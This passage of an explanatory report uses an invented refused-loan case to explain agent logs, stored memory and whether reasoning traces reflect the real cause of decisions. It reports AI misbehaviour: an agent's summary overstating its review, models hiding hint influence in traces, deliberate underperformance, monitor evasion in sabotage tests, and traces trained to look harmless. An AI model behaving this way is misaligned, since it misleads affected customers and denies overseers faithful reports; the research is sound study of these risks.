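6. Tie each sentence to a log entry. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, train a model to write every sentence of its answer together with the tool call behind it, the exact piece of evidence and the relation between them, which can be quotation, compression or inference. A checker then confirms that the call exists, that the evidence is genuine and that it supports the sentence. Numbers need particular care. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits financial reports written by agents, records where each number came from, what it refers to (such as the company, period and unit) and any calculation behind it. A reference alone proves little, since, as *From Agent Traces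 to Trust* (2026) points out, a cited source can be relevant without supporting the claim, and an account can leave out evidence against it.

### The refused loan, as a log and in plain words

This is an invented log for the loan case. "Main" is the lender's agent and "B2" is a sub-agent.

```
01 09:14:02 main application.read   ok       amount=8000 income=blank
02 09:14:03 main memory.read        ok       income=2100/month age=2y
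03 09:14:05 main creditfile.search  timeout
04 09:14:36 main creditfile.search  ok       late_payments=1 search_recorded=yes
05 09:14:38 main subagent.start     ok       run=B2
06 09:14:40 B2   account.read       ok       period=3months
07 09:14:44 main policy.read        ok       product=personal_loan
08 09:14:51 main decision.write     ok       status=refused
09 09:14:52 main letter.send        ok       type=refusal
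```

According to the agent's own summary, it reviewed the customer's full account history, refused the loan because of a late payment, and notified her, but an account based on the log differs.

| Plain account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| We refused your application for $8,000 and sent you a letter. | Entries 1, 8 and 9 |
| Your application did not state your income. We looked up a note from two years ago, which put it at $2,100 a month. | Entries 1 and 2 |
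| We searched your credit file, which shows one late payment. The credit agency recorded this search, and we cannot remove that record ourselves. | Entry 4 for the search; lender's procedure for the rest |
| An earlier search failed. We do not know whether the agency recorded that one too. | Entry 3 |
| We looked at the last three months of your account and at our lending policy. | Entries 5, 6 and 7 |
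| We did not ask for your current income or look further back in your account. | No such entry in the complete log |
| A member of staff can reopen your application. | Lender's procedure, not the log |

The short message to the customer can stay the same. But the lender's staff need this longer account before they write anything, because it shows that the "full account history" covered only three months and that nobody asked about her income. It also raises a question for the lender to settle with the credit agency. A log of only successful calls would have left out the failed search.

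The log records that the agent looked up the income note, but it doesn't explain the refusal. The agent could have ignored the note and still produced the same nine lines, so the account uses "looked up" and not "relied on". To find out whether the note affected the decision, the lender would need a removal test, which means rerunning the case without the note and comparing the results.

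## Explaining what the agent remembered

The log of the refused loan has one entry about memory, recording that the agent read a two-year-old note of the customer's income. She may not know the lender kept it. Before explaining the note to her, the lender has to find out what kind of memory it was, how it reached the model and whether it affected the decision.

### Four kinds of memory

The simplest kind of memory is a saved fact, a short entry such as "works night shifts". The software either puts it in the prompt or retrieves it when the model makes a tool call.

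A second kind consists of passages from past conversations. The software searches old conversations for text that seems relevant to the new request and adds what it finds to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

A profile is a description of the user that a model writes from many conversations and keeps revising. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still use. That version rewrites the profile every 24 hours and supplies it to new conversations. The current version saves separate topics instead. OpenAI has made the opposite change, from a list of items to a summary that ChatGPT continually updates. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the explicit items had served as a "lightweight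 configuration layer".

An agent on a long task may work from a compressed record of its own earlier steps. Early systems gave the model the whole conversation each time, but performance fell as conversations grew, so developers turned to summaries and searches (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*).

### Stored, retrieved and influential

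"We had a note of your income", "the agent looked at the note" and "the note changed the decision" are different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The evidence for the first two depends on the kind of memory.

| Kind of memory | Evidence that the system stored it | Evidence that it reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | The entry, with its date | The tool call that fetched it, or the full prompt |
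| Passage from a past conversation | The old conversation | The search result in the log, or the full prompt |
| Profile written by a model | The version that existed at the time | The full prompt |
| Compressed record of a long task | The compressed text, if anyone can read it | The prompt after the compression |

None of this evidence shows that the memory changed the answer. For that, the lender needs a removal test, whatever the kind of memory.

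Proof that a memory reached the model can also mean very little. If the software inserts a whole profile into every conversation, the model receives every item in it, including those unrelated to the request. A search is more selective, but a result shows only that the search software rated a passage as relevant.

There can be good evidence of how a memory was stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested copies from OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. When ChatGPT saved a memory, the tool call appeared in the history, so the researchers could trace each of 2,050 memories to the user's message just before it. An explainer with a history like this can show where a memory came from, even if nothing shows when the model later used it.

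### What users of the main assistants can see and change

The table draws on Anthropic's help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google also lists a help page on viewing and managing a memory summary. Controls can differ by plan and region.

| What the user wants to do | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See stored information | A memory summary or, in the older version, a list of saved memories | A list of topics to open and read | Saved instructions, past chats and a memory summary |
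| See what an answer drew on | "Sources" under some answers | Searches of past chats, with links to those chats | References in some answers |
| Correct it | Type a correction, or edit a saved memory | Edit a topic, or state the correction in a chat | Change saved instructions, or manage the summary |
| Delete it | Delete the memory and every source that contains it | Delete the topic | Delete the past chat or the saved instruction |

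OpenAI warns that the summary is only a high-level view and may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Sources, the list that can appear below an answer, may not show every factor that shaped it. OpenAI says the listed items "contributed to personalization", but does not explain on the help page how ChatGPT establishes that they influenced the answer. Conversations shared by link do not include the list, so a relative or adviser who receives the link cannot check it.

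Anthropic promises that users can see exactly what Claude remembers about them, but this promise covers only what Claude stores. When Claude searches past chats, the search appears as a tool call and the answer links to those chats. The help page describes no such links for topics stored in memory, so a user who finds a wrong topic does not know which answers it affected.

Google says Gemini "will try" to reference or explain the information it used from connected sources, and that users can ask about it when Gemini doesn't. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) suggests asking "Did you use any info from past chats". The reply is the model's own account, so it cannot replace a record from the software.

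The three products also treat sensitive information differently. Claude stores information on topics such as health or religion only if the user turns on a setting, and it displays a notice each time it does so. It never stores financial account numbers, government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. When its memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

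All these displays show current memory, which may differ from the memory the agent had when it made a decision. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic moved users from the old profile to topics, and until 9 September it offered an export of the old memory to anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move. Anthropic's Enterprise audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits an entry. OpenAI offers a version history of saved memories on some plans. A lender should not depend on such features. Its record of each decision should include a copy of the memories the agent received, because a later correction will otherwise erase the evidence.

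### How memories go wrong

A stored fact such as "Income $2,100 a month" reads the same two years later as on the day it was written, so without a date no one can tell that it may be stale. Assistants update a fact when the user happens to mention a change. The loan customer had no reason to tell her lender about a pay rise, and the income field on her application was blank, so nothing contradicted the old figure.

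A memory can also describe the wrong person. In one case from the ChatGPT histories, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved a name as the user's own. The name may well have been right, but the same process would store the wrong one if the file were a friend's CV. In another case, a user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved that this person's occupation had "changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". Users can spot this failure when they recognise a detail as someone else's. Such errors make explaining harder, because showing a customer the wrong entry may reveal another customer's income.

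In other entries, ChatGPT recorded a guess as a fact. When a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", it saved the memory "User likes Nirvana", which was a reasonable guess but not something the user had said. Dash and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, rate how well the user's history supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings by hand and mostly agreed with them. Some ratings were too low because the memory came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see.

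The ratings may also be too high. The history that GPT-4o read included earlier memories, so a memory that repeated an old mistake could count as well supported. The study's better-known figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is even weaker evidence. It measures how many of a memory's words appear somewhere in that history, and a memory can contain the user's words but still state a wrong conclusion.

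The danger is greater for an agent that acts on what it has stored. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, describe agents that write unsupported conclusions into memory and then build later steps on them. They measure the problem as the share of reasoning steps without enough support:

U(τ) = (number of steps whose support score is below ε) / L

Here τ is the agent's series of reasoning steps, L is the number of steps, and ε is the minimum score. The score, from 0 to 1, depends on the task, the earlier steps and the evidence then available. In their system, the agent looks for faults such as a missing assumption, circular reasoning or an overgeneralisation. It repairs only the faulty steps and repeats the check until it finds no more faults before storing anything in memory. With one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of exact answers on a set of multi-step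 questions from 34.8% to 43.7%, though a method in which models debate each other reached 43.1%. Correct answers are also an indirect measure of reasoning quality, since the researchers stress that an agent can reach one through faulty reasoning. A simpler safeguard for a lender is to label each memory entry as something the customer said, something a document shows or something the agent concluded.

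A summary can drop the words that limited a statement. Suppose the customer had told the lender two years ago that she earned $2,100 a month "while I'm working part-time". A summary that kept only the figure would omit that it applied only while she worked part-time. The lender could find the omission only by comparing the summary with the original conversation, if it kept a copy. With an agent's compressed record of a long task, this comparison may be impossible because part of the record can be encrypted, as it is in OpenAI's Codex.

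Finally, deleted information can survive elsewhere. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind the memory that came from it, which users may not expect. Claude's older profile did drop deleted conversations, so long-time users may still expect it to work that way. To remove something from ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then check for it in the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control only makes references to the information less frequent.

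To stop Gemini from using a past chat to personalise answers, users delete the chat. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If a user deletes an email or photo in a connected app, Gemini may take days to reflect the change. Copies of chats can also exist at more than one company, since Google's *Make the switch* invites people to upload their chat history from other assistants.

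Conclusions drawn from a deleted fact are harder to find than copies of it. If the lender's agent had used the $2,100 figure to write a second note, "low-income customer", deleting the figure would leave that note in place, and a search for "2,100" would not find it. The lender would need a record of which earlier memories the agent used to write each new one.

### What people believe assistants remember

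People don't look for a memory if they don't know it can exist. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought the memory of assistants such as ChatGPT worked. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups:

- Memory lasts only for the current conversation. Some people with this belief opened a new chat to "reset" an assistant that was stuck.
- Memory is part of training, so the company builds private conversations into the model that everyone uses.
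- The assistant actively summarises conversations or picks out points to keep.
- The person does not know how it works, or whether there is a memory at all.

The third belief is closest to how current products work. The people interviewed were young, and most had studied at university, many of them engineering or computing. Even a participant who did AI research had never used the memory feature. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each belief is, but they show which misunderstandings a notice may have to correct. A loan customer with the first belief would assume the lender's agent knew only what was on her application form, while one with the second might fear that other customers could see her income.

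Only 84 of the 2,050 ChatGPT memories in Dash and colleagues' data, or 4%, followed a user's request to remember or forget something. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but that can't explain much of the other 96%. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 35% of participants had health information in theirs. The participants were all regular ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations, and their histories contain the older kind of saved memory, so the figures may not hold for casual users or for the current memory summary.

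When researchers ask people how they would like to control an agent's memory, many want to decide at the moment of saving. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), eight participants discussed choosing, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it. Six discussed separate personas or sessions whose memories do not mix. Five talked about seeing what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer came from. The interviewer had suggested some of these designs, including the control on each message, so the counts do not measure what people would have asked for unprompted. One participant said more control would help only "if AI were not so ableist". Showing such a person what the agent knows does not ensure that it treats them fairly.

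There is less evidence on whether lay people can use interfaces for inspecting memory, because researchers often test them on technical users. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) compared an ordinary chat with one that let people correct earlier messages, add constraints or remove irrelevant material. Of its 17 participants, 15 worked in technology. For *MemoSync* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 software developers about whether they could tell which memory a coding agent was acting on, and when they noticed that a memory was outdated. They also compared two versions of the tool, but both display the agent's memory in a sidebar, so the comparison can test ways of changing memory but not whether seeing it helps.

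*What should AI forget?* (2026) began with incidents in which participants had not wanted an assistant to remember something. The participants then tried two sets of memory controls in prepared scenarios and rated how usable and understandable each set was. Such ratings don't measure whether people understood the memory correctly. A lender could test that by showing its notice to a few customers and asking them which fact is out of date.

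### A memory notice for the refused loan

The lender could send the customer this notice with the refusal. The details are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Part | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Item | We have a note that your income is $2,100 a month. |
| Date | We recorded it on 21 October 2024 and have not updated it since. |
| Origin | Our AI agent wrote the note after a chat in which you asked about an overdraft and told us your income. We can send you a copy of that chat. |
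| Use | The agent looked up this note on 3 November 2026, when it handled your loan application. Your application did not state an income. We have not yet tested whether the note changed our decision. |
| Correction | If the figure is wrong or out of date, reply to this letter with a recent payslip. A member of staff will correct it and look at your application again. |
| After the correction | The agent will stop using the old figure, and we will check for other notes based on it. We will keep a copy with the record of this decision, to show what the agent read. |

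The notice mentions an earlier chat because a customer who thinks memory ends with each conversation would not otherwise understand how the lender got the figure. It does not say that the agent looked up the note *because* the income field was blank. That is likely, but the log shows only that one came after the other.

The origin of the note needs the most care. If the agent estimated her income from payments into her account, the notice should say so, because "told us" would be false. If the lender cannot trace the note to any conversation or document, it should admit this and ask for her current income. The agent could easily write a plausible origin from the note alone, but she would then be checking her memory against a conversation that may never have happened.

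## Showing the agent's reasoning, and why it may not be the real cause

The log of the refused loan shows what the agent did, but not why it refused. The text the model wrote before its decision seems like the place to find out. Suppose this reasoning trace, invented like the rest of the case, reads:

> The applicant wants $8,000. Her credit file shows one late payment. The policy asks for a clean payment record. Refuse.

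A customer who read this would probably conclude that she was denied the loan because of the late payment. She might be right, but the model could have written the same text if the old income note had been the deciding factor.

### What an organisation can show

| Display | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Everything the model wrote before its answer | It can be very long, and may omit the real cause |
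| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of the trace | It loses detail on top of whatever the trace omitted |
| Post-hoc rationale | Reasons written after the answer, or for an answer already settled | A model can write convincing reasons for almost any answer |
| No reasoning | The decision, perhaps with the facts and rules behind it | The reader cannot see how the agent says it weighed them |

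Not every organisation has all four options. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company does not release the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, but developers can request a summary. The same is true of Anthropic's newer Claude models. Raw traces are available from some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on the trace of one such model, and adds that the hosted models will not offer this for now. A bank's choice of model therefore largely determines whether it can show a customer the original trace.

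A summary of a model's reasoning may explain very little. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks for the capital of France and requests a summary. The six-word answer comes with a summary that includes a remark that the fact is well known, an idea about mentioning the charm of Paris, and a decision to be brief. This explains how the model chose its wording, but not how it arrived at Paris.

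Summaries can also be missing. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirms that the o3 model sometimes left them out, particularly when a request included tools. A forum reply about an older model is weak evidence about current products, but agents routinely use tools, so an organisation that plans to show summaries should check that it receives them.

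Post-hoc rationales are easy to produce. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) produced some deliberately by giving a model the correct answer and telling it to "provide a clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer". An employee who asks the loan agent why it refused the customer is making a similar request, since the answer is already fixed and the model only has to support it.

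### How a stated reason comes apart from the cause

A model's stated reasons can be wrong even when it writes them before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a reasoning trace can differ from the computation behind the answer.

In bias-driven rationalisation, something in the prompt pushes the model towards an answer and the trace justifies that answer on other grounds. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

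In silent error correction, the model makes a mistake in the trace and later fixes it without comment. For example, it calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 a few lines later. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

With an unstated shortcut, the model gets its answer partly or wholly by a method it does not describe. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table of rough sums, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school, and did not mention the lookup.

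Some of these failures are harder to find than others. A careful reader can spot a silent correction because the steps contradict each other. To find a bias, someone has to change the input and see whether the answer changes. A shortcut may leave no sign in the text, so finding it can require access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents its model does not have.

Barez and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how language models compute. A model processes many things in parallel, but a written explanation has to present steps in sequence. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the eight times table and carry out the division. A trace that describes only the division omits the other two. The routes are also redundant, so a model can still reach the answer when one is missing. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12"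 from a trace about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. Much of the evidence about how models compute comes from small models, so it may not fully apply to larger ones.

Something similar happens with questions that require two facts. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that models often link the subject of such a question directly to the answer. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the country where a singer was born might connect the singer with the city without ever working out the country. In one study, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the questions no longer allowed such links.

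### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions that a trace should meet before anyone treats it as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and the model would still give the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer depends on the stated reasoning, and not on something else such as a hint.
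- **Completeness.** The trace discloses every factor that was critical to the answer. It does not have to describe every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow the proper standards for the subject, such as logic or the law.

The paper calls soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly, but then says that all four conditions, including soundness, are jointly necessary. For an explainer, it is better to keep soundness separate from faithfulness. If a lender's agent refused someone for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to include that reason.

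The loan trace may fail the other three. If the agent would also have refused a customer with no late payments, the sentence about her credit file was irrelevant and the refusal depended on something else. If the refusal depended on both the late payment and the income note, the trace is relevant but incomplete. Reading the trace more closely would not show which is true.

Many researchers rely on traces without such checks. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts, and had a language model sort them by how they used it. In 21.7% of the papers, the main method or a safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was higher in medical AI (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13. These groups are small, but the researchers checked them more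 thoroughly than the rest, partly by hand. A hospital that buys a diagnostic product because of such a paper also relies on the untested assumption that the traces are faithful.

### Experiments with planted hints

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers introduce a cause they know about. They add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

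Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

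In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed trace was not evidence that the model had disclosed what changed its answer.

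These figures are still widely quoted, but the models are old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. It had four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
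4. For those cases only, a second language model reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

Faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

With 498 questions, the experiment took 41,832 runs and produced 10,276 influenced answers for the judge to assess. Traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of a model was a poor guide to its rate. The type of hint mattered too:

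| What the hint said about the wrong option | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believed it was right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Of these five hints, the false claim about an earlier conversation is the closest to a stored memory. It also had the lowest rate of acknowledgment, and nearly two-thirds of the traces it influenced did not acknowledge it. A false claim about a past answer differs from a note of someone's income, so the figure does not apply directly to an agent's memory. It is still a good reason not to assume that a memory had no influence because the trace does not mention it.

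The higher overall rate does not prove that newer models are more candid, because DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both experiments, also scored higher in this one (74.8%, against 39% in the earlier one). Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement in the judging. The choice of judge alone can change the result greatly. A different procedure, which first searched for keywords and then had three other models vote on the unclear cases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B it gave 98.9%, while the main judge gave 68.3%.

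Young also counted keywords separately in the traces and in the final answers, the part users normally read. About 87.5% of the traces contained words that referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and "systematically suppress" it in their answers. The keyword counts don't establish this, since an answer may omit the hint simply because it is short. Either way, a lender that shows only the agent's final explanation may be leaving out an influence that the trace would have revealed.

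### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Hint experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead examines the inside of a model to test whether the answer was already set before the model wrote any reasoning.

They gave five small models yes-or-no questions of four kinds, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. At the last moment before the reasoning began, they recorded the numbers that represent the model's internal state. They averaged these numbers over the questions to which the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

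w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The resulting direction, w, separates the two answers. On new questions, they measured how closely the model's state lined up with w to predict the final answer. The predictions were very good on most tasks, with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing). The exception was logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on these puzzles, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

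A good prediction does not prove that the early state caused the answer. The researchers therefore added a multiple of w to the model's state while it wrote its reasoning:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the state and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Pushing the state this way often reversed the answer, and did so more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions.

When the researchers altered a model's state to change its answer, its written reasoning changed to match. In one example, a model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. A reader who saw only the invented fact would think it had caused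 the wrong answer, when the actual cause was the researchers' change to the model's state.

The models did not always keep their early answers. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted misleading reasoning into questions about historical anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though the models did not need their own reasoning to answer these questions.

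All five were small instruction-following models. In another test, on a reasoning model, pushes in any direction rarely changed the answer, so the steering result may not hold for the models behind today's agents. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes related research in which models kept writing "performative" reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

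Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute that these experiments show traces to be unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any short description of a huge computation has to leave something out, and omitting the hint does not make the rest false.

They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the influenced traces failed it. They then ran other tests on the failed traces, including one that replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one setting. These traces had affected the answer even though they did not mention the hint. But in most settings, most answers stayed the same without the trace, which suggests that those traces had not affected the answer.

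Another experiment separated two routes by which a hint can influence an answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. To measure each route, Zaman and Srivastava mixed questions and traces from runs with and without the hint:

Direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

Indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

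In both formulas, p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. A "hinted trace" is one the model wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The traces carried part of the hint's influence, so they were not purely rationalisations after the fact.

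The researchers also generated many traces for each question. If c out of n traces mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k traces includes at least one of them is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model at 16 traces, which suggests that single traces often left out something the model could have mentioned. It stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was a tag or a visual marker, extra traces made little difference for any of the three.

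Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. They acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint performed poorly. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. They repeated two of their tests on traces that contained no hint words, and the findings held.

Their argument matters for science, but it helps the loan customer less. Suppose the income note made the agent stricter about the late payment, but the trace recorded only the late payment. On their account, the trace might be incomplete rather than unfaithful. She still would not know about the income note, the one fact she could correct. She also receives only one explanation, so it does not help her that one in 16 might have mentioned her income.

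Another defence of traces is that people also give reasons that aren't their real ones, so it may be unfair to ask more of an agent. Barez and colleagues reply that, in serious matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may examine the inside of a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The point about documents is the most practical for a lender, which would not accept a loan officer's account without looking at the file and can hold an agent to the same standard.

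### When the trace does real work

Whether a trace affects the answer also depends on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct answers with several written steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the error led the model to a wrong answer, the trace was affecting the answer. If the model still reached the right answer, either the trace had little influence or the model had corrected the error.

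With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the results were:

| Type of question | Correct answers in normal use | Runs that followed the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kinds of error differed between the sets, so Jia and Mu also made a fairer comparison using only changed numbers. These led to wrong answers in 3.9% of runs on school mathematics and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company, showed a similar pattern. The planted errors affected a model trained specifically to reason much less, and its results fitted the pattern less closely.

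The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that 24% of the runs on difficult tasks had followed the error, compared with 44% for the same sample under the researchers' labels. The order of the three types of question stayed the same. All the models were small, and "difficult" means difficult for the model being tested.

Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues report that writing out the reasoning improves accuracy mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often makes little difference on questions of knowledge or common sense. This makes the loan trace harder to trust, because comparing one applicant with a written policy is probably easy for a modern agent, and a trace is most likely to have no effect on the answer when the task is easy. But nobody has tested this on loan decisions.

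A reasoning trace can be incomplete even when it affects the agent's answer. Jia and Mu tested whether the written steps drive the answer, not whether they reflect everything that happened inside the model. An agent can refuse a loan because of the reasoning in its trace, while the trace omits what made the agent write it that way.

### Models that can control what they write

Better models may not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

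OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company still wants ways to check a model in addition to reading its reasoning.

A reasoning trace can be useful for monitoring if it reveals some of the model's bad behaviour, even if it omits much else. But a customer who wants a decision explained needs to know the particular factor that decided her case. The more control a model has over its trace, the weaker the trace is as evidence for either purpose.

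Training can make this worse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing its harmful strategies. A lender that trained its agent to write reasons customers find reassuring could likewise end up with explanations that are more plausible but no more faithful.

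### What to write above a displayed trace

A trace can still be worth showing. Barez and colleagues mention the view that a doctor can use a textbook argument to check a diagnosis even if the model reached the diagnosis by another route. The doctor can judge whether the argument is good without knowing whether it caused the answer. A loan customer has less use for such an argument because she wants to know what happened in her own case.

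The heading above the text should therefore state who wrote the text and when, and should not call it the reason for the decision. An untested trace is not enough evidence for headings such as "Why we refused your application" or "How our agent decided".

| Display | Wording the organisation can defend |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Our AI agent wrote this before it gave its decision. It may leave out things that affected the decision. |
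| Reasoning summary | This is a shortened version of what our AI agent wrote before it gave its decision. Both versions may leave out things that affected the decision. |
| Post-hoc rationale | Our AI agent wrote these reasons after the decision. They may not be what led to it. |
| No reasoning | This is the information our AI agent looked up. We have not established which parts affected the decision. |

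General warnings like these are easy to ignore, so the organisation should add anything specific that it knows. The lender knows from the log that the agent looked up an income note which the trace does not mention. It could write:

> Before refusing your application, our AI agent wrote that your credit file shows one late payment. We have not tested whether this was the real reason. The agent also looked up a two-year-old note that your income was $2,100 a month, but did not mention the note in its written reasoning.

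This is honest but not very satisfying, and a customer could fairly ask why the lender has not found out. If the lender cannot find out, it would do better to leave out the trace and send her only the information the agent looked up, because she may still remember a fluent reason despite the warning next to it. If it reruns the case without the income note, it can replace the second sentence with the result.

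## Finding out which inputs changed the decision

The lender knows which four sources the agent looked up before it refused the loan, but not which of them led to the refusal. The lender can use two kinds of methods to find out. One scores how closely each source resembles the agent's answer. The other, the removal test, changes a source to see whether the decision changes.

Resemblance is easier to measure because it doesn't require running the agent again. But a source can resemble an answer without having produced it, so only a removal test directly checks cause. Asking a language model to read the log and name the cause is not a good substitute. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best such attempt on a standard set of failed agent runs identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

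### Scoring sources by resemblance

Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, propose a display for users called a Filtered Decision Log. It appears next to the agent's answer and has three parts:

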